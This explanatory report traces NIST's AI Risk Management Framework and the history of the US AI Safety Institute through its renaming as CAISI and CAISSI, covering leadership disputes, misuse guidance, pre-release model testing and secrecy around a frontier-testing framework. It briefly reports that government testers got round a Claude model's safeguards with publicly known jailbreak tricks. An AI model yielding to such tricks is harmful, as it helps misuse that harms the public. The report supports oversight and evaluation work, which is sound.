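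More than half of the 212 actions are tagged with at least one of these three risks: about 70 with information integrity, nearly 60 with bias and four with the environment. Applying the Action Plan's instruction to the profile would therefore take more than deleting a few words, though much of the advice could survive under other names. Many of the information integrity actions involve tracing where content came from, which is just as useful against fraud, and testing whether a model works equally well in different languages is ordinary quality control.

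NIST has been slow to revise the framework. In March 2026 it still listed a new AI RMF as future work. In June, its *AI Risk Management Framework* page described version 1.0 as "being revised", and in August its AI Resource Center still showed the revision as in progress. Earlier reports that version 2.0 had been published were therefore wrong, and later ones need checking against NIST's site.

NIST has also kept adding profiles. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to point operators towards specific practices when they use AI.

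On 9 November 2026, NIST announced a draft "Super Intelligence (SI)" report, SP 2400-102e2026, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The change in vocabulary may cause some confusion. The report catalogues attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them, with a focus on agents. The announcement does not mention, rename or replace the AI RMF.

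## How was the AI Safety Institute founded, and what did the framework team carry into it?

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023, as the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. Britain created its own institute at the same summit. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had argued that AI companies could not "mark their own homework", and both governments wanted their own officials to be able to examine advanced models.

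For the next three months the American institute had no named leaders, and the government disclosed little about how it would work or who would pay for it.

### Leaders, members and money

On 7 February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer. Kelly, a lawyer and White House economic adviser, had helped design Executive Order 14110, and Tabassi had led the work on the AI RMF. According to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Kelly would handle management and coordination with other agencies, and Tabassi would lead the main technical programmes, including evaluations of large language models.

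Kelly described the mandate as developing guidelines, evaluating models and pursuing fundamental research. Her first priority was the list of tasks the order had given NIST.

Raimondo launched the institute's consortium the next day with more than 200 members, including AI developers, universities, civil society groups and representatives of professions that use AI. Membership cost $1,000 a year, and NIST expected members to contribute to guidelines on red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, security and watermarking, all subjects the order covered.

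That fee would not have paid for an institute, and the order had provided no money. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told VentureBeat that the institute was "an unfunded mandate". Senators from both parties had asked for $10 million in January, and Congress provided it in March. NIST as a whole had about 3,400 staff and a budget of just over $1.6 billion.

Chowdhury still liked the choice of NIST as the institute's home. She said its staff were career employees and therefore "not at the whims of whoever is in power".

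### The dispute over Paul Christiano

Raimondo added five people to the institute's leadership on 16 April 2024. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety, Adam Russell chief vision officer, Mara Campbell acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, Rob Reich senior adviser, and Mark Latonero head of international engagement.

Christiano was the contentious choice. At OpenAI he had helped develop a widely used method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR. In March, before the appointment was official, anonymous sources told a reporter that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. They said staff feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people prioritize extreme risks from AI, could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also complained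 that the hiring had been rushed.

Neither Raimondo nor NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, mentioned the complaints in the official announcement, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Raimondo called the five "the best in their fields", and Locascio welcomed them all.

Anonymous sources reported the threats of resignation, but the underlying worry was already public. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties had written to NIST about a planned partnership with RAND, which has links to effective altruism. They complained that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had not improved through outside criticism. Nothing published identifies the objectors within NIST as members of the framework team, and Tabassi was by then one of the institute's leaders, so the evidence does not establish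 that the framework team was resisting newcomers.

### What passed from the framework team

Tabassi was the clearest link between the framework team and the institute. The Department of Commerce listed her work on the AI RMF among her qualifications. But none of the other seven drafters of the Generative AI Profile appears in the two announcements of the institute's leaders, and most of those leaders came from outside NIST.

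Reva Schwartz, the other prominent figure from the framework, stayed in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, where she led the ARIA testing programme. NIST said ARIA's results would inform the institute's work, so she might contribute methods to the institute even though she was not one of its leaders.

The evidence that the institute took its working methods from the framework team is weaker. The institute invited outsiders to join its consortium and put its draft guidance out for public comment, much as the framework team had done. But NIST had drafted guidance this way long before the AI RMF, so the institute could have adopted the practice from any part of the agency. The consortium also differed from the Generative AI Public Working Group, which was an open online forum. Consortium members signed a research agreement and paid a fee, an arrangement that suited joint technical work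 better but made it harder for small charities to take part.

The transfer of concepts has to be inferred from the texts. The AI RMF applies TEVV throughout a system's life, and the institute's first guidance does the same, from predictions made before training to monitoring after deployment. Tabassi may plausibly have brought the idea to the institute, but other people were also using it. Software engineers test throughout development, and several AI companies had published policies that tied tests to stages of training.

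The documents did not move. The AI RMF and the profile stayed with the Information Technology Laboratory, and the institute wrote something new instead.

### AI 800-1 compared with the profile

The institute's draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), came out on the same day as the Generative AI Profile, but the two documents contain different recommendations for different audiences.

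| | AI 800-1, first draft | Generative AI Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Companies that build foundation models | Any organisation that builds or uses generative AI |
| Risks | Deliberate misuse, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, deception or sexual abuse imagery | Twelve risks, including accidents, bias and copying of protected works |
| Evidence | Predicted and measured capabilities, attempts to defeat safeguards, the reasons for release | Records, tests and user feedback, chosen from 212 actions |

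Under AI 800-1, a developer first writes down who might misuse its model and how, for example a small group trying to make a toxin. Before training, the developer uses an existing model as a guide to estimate how much the new one could help these people. It also decides what level of risk it would not accept and protects the model's weights against theft.

After building the model, the developer measures the dangerous capability and has a red team try to get past the safeguards. It should release the model only if the remaining risk is within the limit it set. After release, it watches for misuse and publishes information about how it manages the risk.

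Parts of AI 800-1 resemble the profile, which also advises developers to plan tests before building a highly capable model. The two texts appeared together, so it is unclear from the resemblance which influenced the other. They differ mainly in structure, since AI 800-1 arranges its advice as a sequence leading to one decision, whereas the profile offers a list from which an organisation picks. AI 800-1 therefore sets a stricter standard for evidence of safety, but its scope is much narrower. For example, a company could follow all of its advice without learning whether its chatbot invents drug doses. Like the AI RMF, it also leaves the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

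The institute published a second draft in January 2025. The new draft added material on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and expanded its coverage of openly released models and of companies other than the original developer. President Trump had revoked the order by the time comments were due in March, and no final version appears to have followed.

### From guidance to testing

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. For the first time, officials at NIST could regularly check a leading developer's statements about an unreleased model against their own tests.

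The AI RMF could not have provided this work, because it is written for the organisation that owns the system. Under Measure 2.6, the safety subcategory, a company tests its own system and NIST never sees the model. Another company can use different tests under the same subcategory, so nobody can compare their results.

An outside tester needs the model itself, early enough for the results to matter, along with biologists and security experts who can write hard questions and judge the answers, and enough computing power to run the tests. The developer needs a promise that its secrets will be safe. A list of outcomes provides none of these things, and NIST could get them only by agreement.

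The institute published its first results with its British counterpart in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers examined the model's abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development. They also tried publicly known tricks for getting round its safeguards, and most of them worked, a finding that might never appear in a company's paperwork. A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

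The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every developer of the most advanced models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined by 2026, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, which adds that no statute lets the testers delay or block a model. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website describing these three newer agreements.

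### The change to CAISI

Kelly left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Also that February, the Trump administration sent a delegation to the international AI summit in Paris that included no one from the institute.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The charge was odd, because the institute's guidance was voluntary and its main standard was still a draft. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact within the government.

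CAISI's new mission included resisting foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome. Its work still included evaluation and security, and it was to work with the Information Technology Laboratory, where the AI RMF had stayed.

The two best-known framework authors have since left NIST. Tabassi went to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, to direct its work on AI and emerging technology. Schwartz co-founded Civitaas Insights, which studies how AI performs in real use, the subject she had worked on at ARIA. Two other drafters of the profile, Patrick Hall and Chloe Autio, had careers largely outside government. Hall teaches at George Washington University, and Autio is a policy consultant.

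### Three directors in four months

CAISI's difficulties in 2026 began in April, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director and then replaced him within days.

The accounts agree that the administration chose Burns and then dropped him, but they differ on how it happened. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked Burns and described a change of plan made while he was still completing his entry paperwork. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Trump administration taps Chris Fall to lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign.

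His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and worked at MITRE, a research nonprofit that serves the government. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported his resignation on 20 July, three months after he started. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites an official who said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by early November.

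### The end of public reports

In June 2026, the administration also ordered CAISI to pause publication of its model assessments while officials carried out Executive Order 14409, Trump's order on advanced models, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials to ask that CAISI's research be published where possible, arguing that it helped American companies build better models and tests (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing what it found about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards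 and Innovation*, 2026).

Publishing mattered more for CAISI than it would for a regulator, because public reports were its main way to influence anyone other than the developer and the government.

### A new name and new supervisors

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By October, probably because of that order, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses human abilities, but the centre did not take on a new mission concerning such systems.

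Control of the centre was also changing. In the spring, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to manage it jointly. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on The Information's reporting. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

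Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November, staff were reporting informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, ABC News, 2026). Critics worried that political staff might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre's allocation was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

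The evidence so far favours the critics, since the centre has already lost a director and its public reports after White House intervention. The new arrangement has not brought stability either. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* that Cairncross lost his post in November. Chowdhury was right in 2024 that career staff would not change with each president, but their managers and their freedom to publish could.

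### The unpublished framework for testing frontier models

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for the voluntary framework on early access to models, but it does not mention CAISI and gives NIST only an advisory role. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, decides which models have strong enough cyberattack capabilities to be covered.

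The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but officials would not say what the final version contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials reviewed it with companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

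Reuters says CAISI plays a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, but doesn't describe that role. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. CAISI had been running such evaluations since 2024, so its agreements may have served as a model. Without the framework's text, nobody outside can confirm this or tell how much the centre decides.

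The order classifies only the benchmarking and the threshold, and leaves the framework unclassified. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published cyber test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres check the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who receive covered models early. The extra step would take time and money, but these centres already hold defence contracts and have secure facilities.

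Under that proposal, NIST would again write criteria that outsiders can read and criticise, as it did for the AI RMF. For now, a company that was not at the August meeting has to decide whether to volunteer for a process whose terms it may not have seen.
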